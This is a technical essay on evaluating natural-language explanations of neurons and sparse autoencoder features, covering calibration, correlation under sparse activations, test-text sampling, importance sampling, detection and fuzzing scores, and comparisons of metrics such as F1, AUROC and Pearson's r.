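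Van Calster and colleagues list four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall rate of disease.
- Weak calibration also requires the predictions to be neither too extreme nor too moderate. Researchers check this with an intercept, which should be 0, and a slope, which should be 1.
- Moderate calibration requires the observed rate to match the prediction at every level of predicted risk, so that the calibration curve follows the diagonal.
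- Strong calibration requires the same for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopic.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines moderate calibration as P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r, where Y = 1 means the patient has the disease, S is the predicted risk, and r is a level of risk, not a correlation. The equivalent for a feature is that the true activation averages x across tokens where the predicted activation is x. Predictor B, the on/off predictor that used the group averages, meets this standard, but Predictor A meets it only after a fitted line corrects its level and scale.

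AUROC measures only discrimination, because changing the predictions without changing their order does not affect it. Using it for a feature also requires a cut-off between active and inactive tokens, and it ignores differences in activation among the active ones. Correlation takes those differences into account. It ignores errors in level and slope, the two things weak calibration covers, but a bend in the calibration curve lowers it. Correlation therefore mainly measures discrimination, but is also somewhat sensitive to the shape of the calibration curve.

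The medical literature partly supports the defence of correlation. Van Calster and colleagues treat poor calibration as a problem researchers can often correct by changing the intercept or refitting the model. One of their examples is a model for diagnosing obstructed coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centers and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In that test, the AUROC was 0.69. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predicted risks were too extreme and too high overall. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck data improved the calibration. But until someone corrects a model, doctors and patients will act on the wrong numbers, so Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to report calibration as well as discrimination.

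### What a fitted line cannot supply

The slope and intercept come from the feature's activations, so a small error after fitting doesn't show that the explanation contained any information about activation levels. But fitting alone barely improves the score, because an explanation with no useful information gets a least-squares slope and an R² close to zero. The larger problem is that fitting also hides whether the levels are right when an explanation does include them.

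Some explanations of vision neurons do include activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each weight multiplies the probability that the concept is present in the image. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also tests explanations that link combinations of concepts to ranges of activation. When a combination is present, the predicted activation is the middle of its range. The paper scores both kinds of explanation by correlation, which measures whether the weights or ranges are right relative to each other but not whether they are right in the neuron's units.

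Even explicit numbers may need adjusting to the simulator. Oikarinen and Weng's method has two versions, one that uses human labels for the images and one that uses an image-and-text model. The two versions often find similar concepts but give them different weights. For one neuron, the weight of "wind instrument" is 1.30 in the first version and 3.47 in the second. Oikarinen and Weng attribute this to differences in how the versions estimate whether a concept is present, and conclude that the size of the predictions needs calibrating to the simulator. A penalty for wrong units would therefore be unfair to some of these explanations too.

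A more serious problem is that a single line fitted to each feature cannot correct errors that depend on context. Bills and colleagues found what they call a "don't stop" neuron. Suppose a similar feature activates at 6 on "stop" after "don't", at 2 on "stop" elsewhere, and at 0 on all other words. In 1,000 tokens, each kind of "stop" occurs ten times. If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the simulator may predict 10 for all twenty occurrences of "stop" and 0 for the other tokens. The correlation is 0.89, and the fitted line turns every 10 into 4. This is 2 too low when "stop" follows "don't" and 2 too high when it doesn't, so the prediction is wrong on every token where the feature is active.

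The fit may also fail on new kinds of text. OpenAI warned in its announcement that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because the explanations only describe a correlation. A hospital's prediction model can similarly lose its calibration when another hospital uses it, even if its ranking of patients remains useful.

People who read an explanation in a database don't have a fitted line. Someone who reads "words beginning with w" has to guess whether "was" activates the feature strongly, weakly or not at all. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations from OpenAI's release as predictions of when a neuron is active. Even among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring, precision was only 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur. A better correlation score would not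 give readers a threshold between on and off, but a database could help them by listing typical activations for a few example words.

Researchers who use correlation could also report the slope and intercept with almost no extra work. For raw ratings, these two numbers convert each rating into a predicted activation. In the wolf sentence, the fitted line reaches zero at a rating of 0.8, so the simulator's rating of 1 for "the" and "here" was effectively a prediction that the feature was off. Because features have different units, researchers who want to compare slopes between features need to divide each slope by the standard deviation of that feature's activations.

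If predictions are already calibrated, the slope and intercept on new texts should be close to 1 and 0, and any departure shows that the fit did not carry over. Computing them separately for different kinds of text can also reveal errors that don't show up in a single fit to all the texts. For the "don't stop" feature, one simulated point corresponds to 0.6 units of activation in texts where "stop" always follows "don't" and 0.2 in texts where it never does, so the pooled slope of 0.4 is wrong for both.

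## Sparse activations and the choice of test texts

The explanation "the word 'stop'" had a correlation of 0.89 in the previous section, although its fitted predictions were wrong on every token where the feature was active. The correlation was high because the simulator separated the 20 active tokens from the 980 inactive ones. Most SAE features are inactive on an even larger share of tokens, so correlation may depend mainly on whether the simulator correctly predicts when the feature is active. It also depends on which texts the researchers test, because a small random sample will rarely contain tokens that activate the feature.

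### A perfect on/off predictor

Suppose a simulator predicts 1 on every token where a feature is active and 0 on every other token. Let p, without a subscript, be the share of tokens that are active, and let m be the feature's average activation on those tokens. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation of the active values divided by m.

The predictions have a variance of p(1 − p). The average activation over all tokens is pm and the average squared activation is pm²(1 + CV²), so the variance of the activations is pm²(1 − p + CV²). The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, which is pm − p × pm, or p(1 − p)m. The correlation is therefore

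$$r = \frac{p(1-p)m}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\; p m^2 (1 - p + \mathrm{CV}^2)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2/(1-p)}}$$

For a rare feature, 1 − p is close to 1, so r depends almost entirely on how much the active values vary. When CV is 0.5, as it is for the "don't stop" feature with its activations of 2 and 6, r is 0.89. When CV is 1, as it is for an exponential distribution, in which most activations are weak and a few are strong, r is 0.71.

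A simulator that also predicts activation levels can do better or worse than this. Suppose it always correctly predicts whether the feature fires, and its predictions on the active tokens have the same coefficient of variation (CV) as the true values. If ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true values on those tokens, the overall correlation for a rare feature is (1 + ρCV²)/(1 + CV²).

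| Predictions on the active tokens | r if CV = 0.5 | r if CV = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same value every time | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Varied, but unrelated to the true values | 0.80 | 0.50 |

So levels affect correlation, but getting them completely wrong may lower it only a little. When CV is 0.5, a simulator whose predictions vary this much needs a ρ of at least 0.47 to beat one that always predicts the same value. For the "don't stop" feature, a simulator could predict 2 where the activation is 6 and 6 where it is 2, and still get an r of 0.59, which is higher than any of the five descriptions that Cunningham and colleagues listed scored.

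An experiment with the explainer's prompt is consistent with this. OpenAI's prompt lists every token with its activation. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) replaced this list with the plain text and a list of the most strongly activating tokens, without any numbers. The average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and stayed at 0.174 when GPT-4 wrote them. Explanations written without the activation values therefore scored at least as well. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle with too much complexity, so GPT-3.5 may have used the numbers poorly. But the formula shows that even using them well might not have raised the score much.

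### Correlation on the active tokens alone

Computing a second correlation over only the tokens where the feature is actually active directly tests whether a simulator predicts levels. For "the word 'stop'", this correlation is undefined because the simulator predicted 10 on all twenty tokens. For a simulator that distinguished "don't stop" from other uses of "stop", it would be 1. The difference is much less visible in the overall scores of 0.89 and 1.00.

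The within-active correlation can't replace the overall one, because it leaves out every false alarm. It also tends to be lower, since the active values cover a narrower range than the active and silent values together. Bland and Altman showed that a narrower range lowers r, so a within-active correlation of 0.4 may be respectable.

A bigger difficulty is that many tests contain too few active tokens to support conclusions about one feature's levels. With 30 active tokens, a simulator whose levels are unrelated to the true ones will get a within-active correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of tests. An average over hundreds of features can still be informative.

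The on/off formula is useful even without a second correlation, because a researcher can calculate p and CV from the activations alone and report, as a benchmark, the score a perfect on/off predictor would get on the same tokens. An r of 0.7 is close to the score for perfect detection if a feature's benchmark is 0.71, but if the benchmark is 0.98, the simulator must have made mistakes about when the feature fires or predicted very wrong levels.

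### A few large activations and many ties

A single large activation can determine the score. Suppose a feature activates at 50 on one token, 2 on twenty others, and 0 on the remaining 979. A simulator that predicts only the largest activation and misses the other twenty gets an r of 0.98. One that predicts all twenty correctly but misses the largest gets 0.17.

The twenty weaker activations may reach the explainer as zeros. On a scale where 50 becomes 10, an activation of 2 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0. The explainer would then describe only what causes the largest activation, and its explanation would still get a high simulation score.

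This can happen without any outlier. If a rare feature's active values follow an exponential distribution, a perfect on/off predictor has a correlation of 0.71 with its activations. If the predictor marks only activations above the feature's average active value, it labels 63% of the activations as silent, but its correlation rises to √(2/e), or 0.86. An explanation can therefore get a higher correlation by leaving out weaker activations.

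Whether this is a fault depends on how the explanation is used. In this example, the above-average activations account for 92% of the sum of squared activations, so they matter most when replacing the feature's values with predicted ones. But anyone using the explanation to tell whether the feature was active on a particular token would be wrong about most of the active tokens.

Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks, can limit the influence of large values. Tied values share their average rank, so when 99% of a feature's activations are zero, 99% of the tokens are tied, and the result depends on how the simulator treats those tokens.

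If the simulator predicts exactly 0 on every silent token and 1 on every active one, Spearman's correlation is 1.00 to two decimals. Putting the active tokens in reverse order doesn't change this, because their ranks all lie within the top 1%. Now suppose the simulator orders the active tokens perfectly, but its predictions on the silent ones vary slightly and at random, say between 0.01 and 0.02. Their true ranks are tied and their predicted ranks are not, which lowers Spearman's correlation to

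$$\sqrt{1 - (1-p)^3}$$

If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and the simulator ranks all of those tokens highest, small variations in its predictions for the inactive tokens can still lower Spearman's correlation to about 0.17. The same variations would barely change Pearson's r. They are likely because simulated activations are usually probability-weighted averages, and Spearman's correlation would then depend more on the simulator's rounding than on the explanation.

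Neurons in GPT-2 XL rarely have an activation of exactly zero, so ties matter less for them. But the neuron is near its resting level on most of the tokens being ranked, and few explanations are meant to predict the order of those tokens.

### Why tests combine top and random texts

If a feature fires on one text in 1,000, ten random texts have only a 1% chance of including one where it fires. In the other 99% of tests, r is undefined. Top-and-random sampling avoids this by adding some of the feature's most activating texts to the random ones.

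Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons why Bills and colleagues did this. Neurons activate rarely, which makes a representative sample hard to get. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a simple explanation of everything a neuron does may not exist. Bills and colleagues wanted to test their method as it would work if someone had already solved that second problem, and the strongest activations are more likely to share one meaning. They also reported scores on random texts, which were generally quite low, while the top-and-random scores were more encouraging.

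The second reason is weaker for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Researchers train SAEs to produce features with one meaning each, and a test that assumes a single meaning can't show whether the training worked. The first reason is stronger for these features, because they are often active on very few tokens.

The score also depends on how the test texts are sampled. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol that tests each explanation on five highly activating fragments of text and five random ones. The random fragments must have "non-zero variation", meaning that the feature's activation changes somewhere in the fragment. For an SAE feature, this excludes every text on which the feature is inactive throughout, so the score does not penalize an explanation for wrongly predicting activity on such texts. The protocol also skips features that vary in fewer than 20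 of the 50,000 fragments in its collection (0.04%), so the average score leaves out the rarest features.

### An explanation twice as broad as the feature

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of texts, always with the same strength, and its explanation covers all of these texts plus an equal number on which the feature is silent. Someone who relied on this explanation would be wrong about half of the texts it covers. For simplicity, count each text as one case. On a large uniform sample, r is

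$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.998}{0.002 \times 0.999}} \approx 0.71$$

If we test the same explanation on 25 top texts and 25 random ones, the simulator is right about all the top texts. It can be wrong about a random text only if that text is among the 0.1% that the explanation wrongly covers. There is a 98% chance that none of the 25 is, and then r is exactly 1. If one of them is, r is still 0.96, because k false alarms among the random texts give r = √((25 − k)/(25 + k)).

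Even much broader explanations can do well:

| Texts covered, as a multiple of activating texts | r on a uniform sample | Chance of no false alarm among 25 random texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 7% |

An explanation that matches a hundred times as many texts as the feature fires on will typically produce two or three false alarms in the test, which gives an r of about 0.9. On ordinary text, the same explanation would be nearly useless for predicting when the feature fires.

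Top-and-random sampling also conceals explanations that are too narrow. If an explanation covers only the strongest tenth of the texts that activate the feature, all 25 top texts will probably fall within that tenth. The random texts are unlikely to include any of the other nine tenths, so r will probably be 1 again.

Testing on the top activations also hides errors of strength, because those activations are similar in size. Suppose the strongest activation in each of 1,000 activating texts follows an exponential distribution. Across all these texts and a much larger number of silent ones, an on/off predictor has a correlation of 0.71. The top 25 activations average about 4.7 times the mean of the 1,000, and their standard deviation is about equal to the mean of the 1,000, so their CV is only 0.21. For a test on these 25 texts and 25 silent ones, the on/off formula gives a correlation of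 0.96.

Real tests detect more errors than these examples suggest, because they usually score individual tokens rather than whole texts. Most tokens in a top-activating text don't activate the feature, and the simulator can wrongly predict activation on them. If an explanation covers all years but the feature responds only to "2000", a top text that also mentions 1998 will reveal the error. The test will still miss errors on words that rarely appear near the feature's strongest triggers.

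### How OpenAI's best explanations did on other texts

The precision of 0.64 in the previous section comes from a test on texts chosen to find the explanations' mistakes. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's release that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI had announced about a thousand such neurons.

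The researchers read each explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on the words and phrases the explanation describes, and on nothing else. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To find false alarms, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. For explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handled badly, they used a program instead.

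Precision, the share of explanation-matching strings that activated the neuron, was 0.64. Recall, the share of activating strings that matched the explanation, was 0.50. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week" but did not activate in a sentence about Thursday. Another, supposedly for color words, activated on "violet" but not on "magenta".

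The simulation scores didn't show which of these explanations were better. Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score.

Huang and colleagues explain with an example how a high score can go with low precision. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If n% of texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

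$$1 - (1 - n\%)^5 \approx 5n\%$$

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that a test includes such a text is about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although its precision is 0.50 when the test includes equal numbers of "2000" and "2001".

OpenAI's test could catch slightly more than the argument implies, because a text about the year 2000 is more likely than a random one to mention 2001. More importantly, the argument counts against the choice of texts rather than against correlation. If "2000" and "2001" were equally common and the neuron always had the same activation on "2000", the correlation over the whole corpus would be about 0.71, as in the example of the explanation that was twice too broad. F1 computed on five top and five random texts would have missed the same error.

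The −0.1 comes only from neurons with scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken the relationship even if the score worked well across all neurons. With 300 neurons, it is also compatible with no relationship. The result therefore shows that the score was little help in choosing among the best explanations, but an explanation scoring 0.8 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

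The cut-off at zero is also strict. An explainer that received only a neuron's strongest activations had little chance of describing what makes the neuron weakly positive, and every weak activation outside the explanation lowers recall. Precision gives every word on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, so a neuron that responds to common color words but not to "magenta" would do better on ordinary text than in this test.

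Selecting neurons by their scores probably contributed too, because some neurons scored high on ten texts only by chance. Lee and colleagues noticed such an effect when they compared prompts on neurons that OpenAI's original prompt had explained well. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt performed best on these neurons but had no advantage on randomly chosen ones.

Huang and colleagues swapped neuron activations between prompts. On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons selected by their explanations changed the model's answers about as often as swapping those of randomly selected neurons.

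These findings are about GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, and both explainers and features have changed since. The sampling problem remains because it depends on how rarely a feature activates, which a better explainer doesn't change.

### Sampling the weaker activations

One partial remedy is to stop relying on the strongest activations. In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model decides which texts activate a feature. EleutherAI draws activating texts from each tenth of the activation distribution and adds twenty random texts that do not activate the feature. Neuronpedia lists a related EleutherAI test that also samples activating texts from different quantiles.

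Sampling this way exposes explanations that are too narrow, because the test includes weak and moderate activations. It does little to expose explanations that are too broad. In the example where the explanation covers twice as many texts as it should, twenty random texts that don't activate the feature have only a 2% chance of including one that the explanation wrongly covers.

Researchers could look for false alarms directly by testing words that fit the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did. But a test full of such words doesn't resemble ordinary text, so its correlation doesn't show how well the explanation predicts activations on ordinary text. To estimate the correlation on ordinary text, researchers have to know how much they oversampled each kind of text.

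### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the informative cases more often and then gives each of them less weight. Suppose we want the average of some quantity h over all texts. Let u(x) be the chance of drawing text x under uniform sampling and q(x) the chance we actually give it. The estimate from n sampled texts is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)\, \frac{u(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A text that is ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight.

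In the earlier example, the feature fires on 0.1% of texts and the explanation covers twice as many. If we could draw 25 texts on which the feature fires, 25 that the explanation wrongly covers, and 25 from the remaining 99.8%, the unweighted correlation over these 75 texts would be 0.50. This is too low because false alarms are far too common in this sample. Weighting the three groups by their real shares gives the correct value, 0.71. A uniform sample would need about 3,000 texts for a 95% chance of containing even one false alarm.

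We don't know in advance which texts the explanation wrongly covers. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Weng and two colleagues, CVPR 2026) addresses this problem for neurons in image classifiers. Human raters judge whether the concept in an explanation is present in each image. The score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations over the full range of images, rather than just the most activating ones.

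Such a test would be expensive without careful sampling. Labeling all 50,000 images in the collection costs about $600 for one neuron and one explanation, and could cost about $1 million for a few thousand neurons.

The correlation is the average, over all images, of the standardized activation times the standardized label. The most efficient scheme would therefore sample each image in proportion to the absolute value of that product. The activations are known, but the labels aren't known until raters provide them, so the researchers first had SigLIP, an image-and-text model, guess them. They gave the sampling probabilities based on these guesses a weight of 80% and uniform sampling a weight of 20%, so that every image could be selected and none could count more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample. SigLIP's guesses affect how precise the estimate is but don't bias it.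 This sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

Raters' mistakes are a separate problem, and a serious one for rare concepts. The researchers estimated that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images and two of three raters say it is present. A majority vote would count it as present, but by Bayes's rule the probability is only 15%, because an image without the concept and two mistaken raters is a more likely combination than an image with it and one mistaken rater. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%. Using such probabilities as labels, with either a fixed starting probability or one from SigLIP, reduced the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3.

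Together, the two techniques cut the study's cost by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. That paid for three ratings on each of 180 images for 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. The pairs came from five explanation methods, each applied to 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer.

| Method | Average r, ResNet-50 | Average r, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.25 |
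| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DnD | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations, the method from Oikarinen and Weng's earlier paper, did best even though the researchers limited it to one concept per neuron. They think this is because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use large language models to write their explanations, did no better than the simpler CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The researchers attribute this to the uneven quality of MAIA's and DnD's descriptions and to their focus on highly activating images, which leads to overly specific explanations. Being overly specific would have lowered their scores only slightly in a test on top activations alone.

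The winning method, Linear Explanations, had some advantages. The researchers who ran the study also developed it, and it finds explanations using SigLIP, which also supplied the starting probabilities for the labels in these results. When the researchers instead used the same starting probability for every image, Linear Explanations still came first on both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer shrank to 0.102 against 0.093, a difference well within chance. A separate check supports the ranking. The researchers used explanations from four of the methods to pick ResNet-50 neurons that might recognize new classes of image, and the neurons picked with Linear Explanations were the best classifiers on all three datasets tested.

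The scores are low partly because the raters gave yes-or-no answers, which cannot predict differences in activation among images that show the concept. But this alone doesn't explain averages around 0.2. Even when activations are exponentially distributed, a yes-or-no label that picks out the right images can reach a correlation of about 0.8. Rater errors, neurons with several meanings and poor explanations must account for most of the gap.

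The ranking may not carry over to SAE features. The researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on these features because they are more likely to have a single meaning that highly activating inputs reveal. If so, testing on top activations would also be less misleading for them, though it would still not detect explanations that are too broad.

Importance sampling should be easier to use for text features in one respect, because a language model can replace the human raters. But it still depends on a good guide to decide what to oversample. Guided sampling with 180 images reduced the average relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for image concepts that SigLIP could recognize almost perfectly, but the error was still 27% for concepts on which SigLIP did little better than chance. For the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", a plain text search would find the passages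 that mention 2001. An explanation such as "actions performed by a subject or object" has no such obvious search term, so the researcher would need another language model to guess which passages it covers.

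## Metrics that treat an explanation as a classifier

For a sparse feature, most of the correlation comes from predicting which tokens activate it. A researcher could therefore ask a language model only whether the feature is active, not how strongly, which is easier and takes less compute. The explanation then serves as a classifier that sorts texts into two groups, and the researcher counts the mistakes.

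### The case for a yes-or-no test

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that an explanation of an SAE feature should separate the texts that activate the feature from those that don't. This is because a simple predictor would capture most of the feature's variance by outputting the feature's average active value when it predicts that the feature will fire, and zero otherwise.

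We can check this by squaring the previous section's correlations for a perfect on/off predictor, which gives the share of a rare feature's variance that the predictor explains. That share is 80% when the coefficient of variation of the active values is 0.5, and 50% when it is 1, so the argument holds unless the active values vary a lot.

Paulo and colleagues also object that simulation tests concentrate on activating texts, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. This objection concerns the choice of texts, and it also applies to their own tests, which use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts.

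EleutherAI, where most of this team works, had made a related argument in 2024. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI thought simulation scored the broad explanation too highly, because a simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. Whether the correlation is high depends on the texts. The explanation twice as broad as its feature scored 0.71 on a large uniform sample but usually 1 on top and random texts.

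### Detection and fuzzing

In a detection test, a language model receives the explanation and five short texts in random order. It returns a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each text it classifies as containing the feature. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation is about the "tight end" position in American football, so the right answer is 1 for a text about a tight end and 0 for one about a defensive end. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct answers.

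Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The researcher puts markers around some tokens in each text, and the language model decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In the football example, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are not.

In EleutherAI's original version, the wrongly marked examples were activating texts with the marks on inactive tokens. An explanation that only identified the topic would do badly, because every example had the right topic. But EleutherAI reported that the language model rejected almost none of the wrongly marked texts. Neuronpedia's version instead puts the wrong marks in texts that don't activate the feature.

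Another weakness of fuzzing is that a scorer can do well without using the explanation, as Chen found in the tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 small features. Most activating texts in those tests are 17-token snippets with the strongest activation in the middle, so the middle token is nearly always marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

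Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. But a rule that used only the number of marks, not their reconstructed positions, still scored 0.969. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely chose that answer. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks.

### Cost and agreement with simulation

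Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

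Simulating a whole text at once requires the probabilities of the prompt tokens, which the providers of the best closed models did not supply. Researchers using those models would have needed the slower method, which cost more than 30 times as much as fuzzing.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but their scores are not interchangeable with simulation scores. Across 800 explanations of features in Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is closer because it also tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens, not only the right texts.

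One explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to tell a marked link from other marked text, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the link activate the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The marked verbs fit the description, but so do verbs in many texts that don't activate the feature.

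Human judgments don't settle which score is best. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fit the texts, and the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Scores may also change when someone repeats the test with other texts or another explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable of four scores and that fuzzing was unreliable.

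A detection score can stay high even when an explanation is far too broad, because random non-activating texts do little to expose the problem, as the previous section showed. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of texts and its explanation covers all of these plus 99 times as many others. The explanation then wrongly covers about 10% of the non-activating texts, so a perfect scorer would get all the activating texts right and 90% of the others, for a detection score of 0.95. Yet 99 of every 100 ordinary texts that match the explanation would not activate the feature. As one remedy, EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues both suggest taking the counterexamples from texts that activate similar features.

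### Six measures and a neuron for pets

The score of 0.95 came from averaging two kinds of success, and other averages would have given very different results. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the choice of average with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. The test has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three.

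"Dog" covers two of the three active pictures and no inactive ones, so its recall is 0.67 and its precision is 1. "Animal" covers all six pictures, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. The right answer, "pet", scores 1 on both metrics, but neither metric alone can single it out, because it ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision.

Two measures combine them. Let TP be the number of active pictures that the explanation covers, FP the number of inactive ones it covers, and FN the number of active ones it misses. Then

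$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the measure of overlap used in the early work on vision neurons. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two metrics rank explanations in the same order.

AUROC is the probability that an explanation predicts a higher activation for a randomly chosen picture that activates the feature than for one that doesn't, with ties counted as half. For yes-or-no predictions, it equals balanced accuracy.

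AUPRC averages the precision at every possible cut-off, weighting each value by the recall gained at that cut-off. For "dog", a cut-off that accepts only the dog pictures finds two-thirds of the active pictures at a precision of 1. Accepting everything adds the last third at a precision of 0.5. The AUPRC is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.83.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | AUROC | AUPRC | Pearson's r |
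|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |

"Pet" scores higher than any other explanation on every measure except recall and precision, though r is undefined for "animal" because its prediction never varies. On such a small and balanced set of pictures, there is little reason to prefer one of the measures that rank "pet" first over the others.

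### Removing and adding labels

In the same paper, Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng put the evaluation methods of 19 studies into a common form. Each method compares a neuron's activations on a set of inputs with the degree to which the explanation's concept is present in each input. The methods differ in the metric, in who or what judges whether the concept is present, in the size of the inputs (a token, a pixel or a whole picture), and in which inputs they use. Under this description, a common procedure in which people judge whether an explanation fits the pictures that activate a neuron most measures only recall.

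The researchers then tested 18 metrics by damaging a correct explanation and checking whether each metric's score fell. In the Missing Labels Test, they deleted each "concept present" label with a probability of one half, to simulate an explanation that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they added "present" labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, to simulate one that is too broad. They put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a drop only if it was larger than 0.001.

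They ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings. Six used image models, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, where each neuron predicts one particular token. They also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and were active on between 50% and 0.01% of inputs. A metric passed if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in both versions of both tests. The percentages below are for the real neurons.

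| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
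| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | No |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Inverse AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the two lists and use the neuron to predict the concept. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. WPMI, a weighted form of mutual information, passed or failed depending on its parameter settings.

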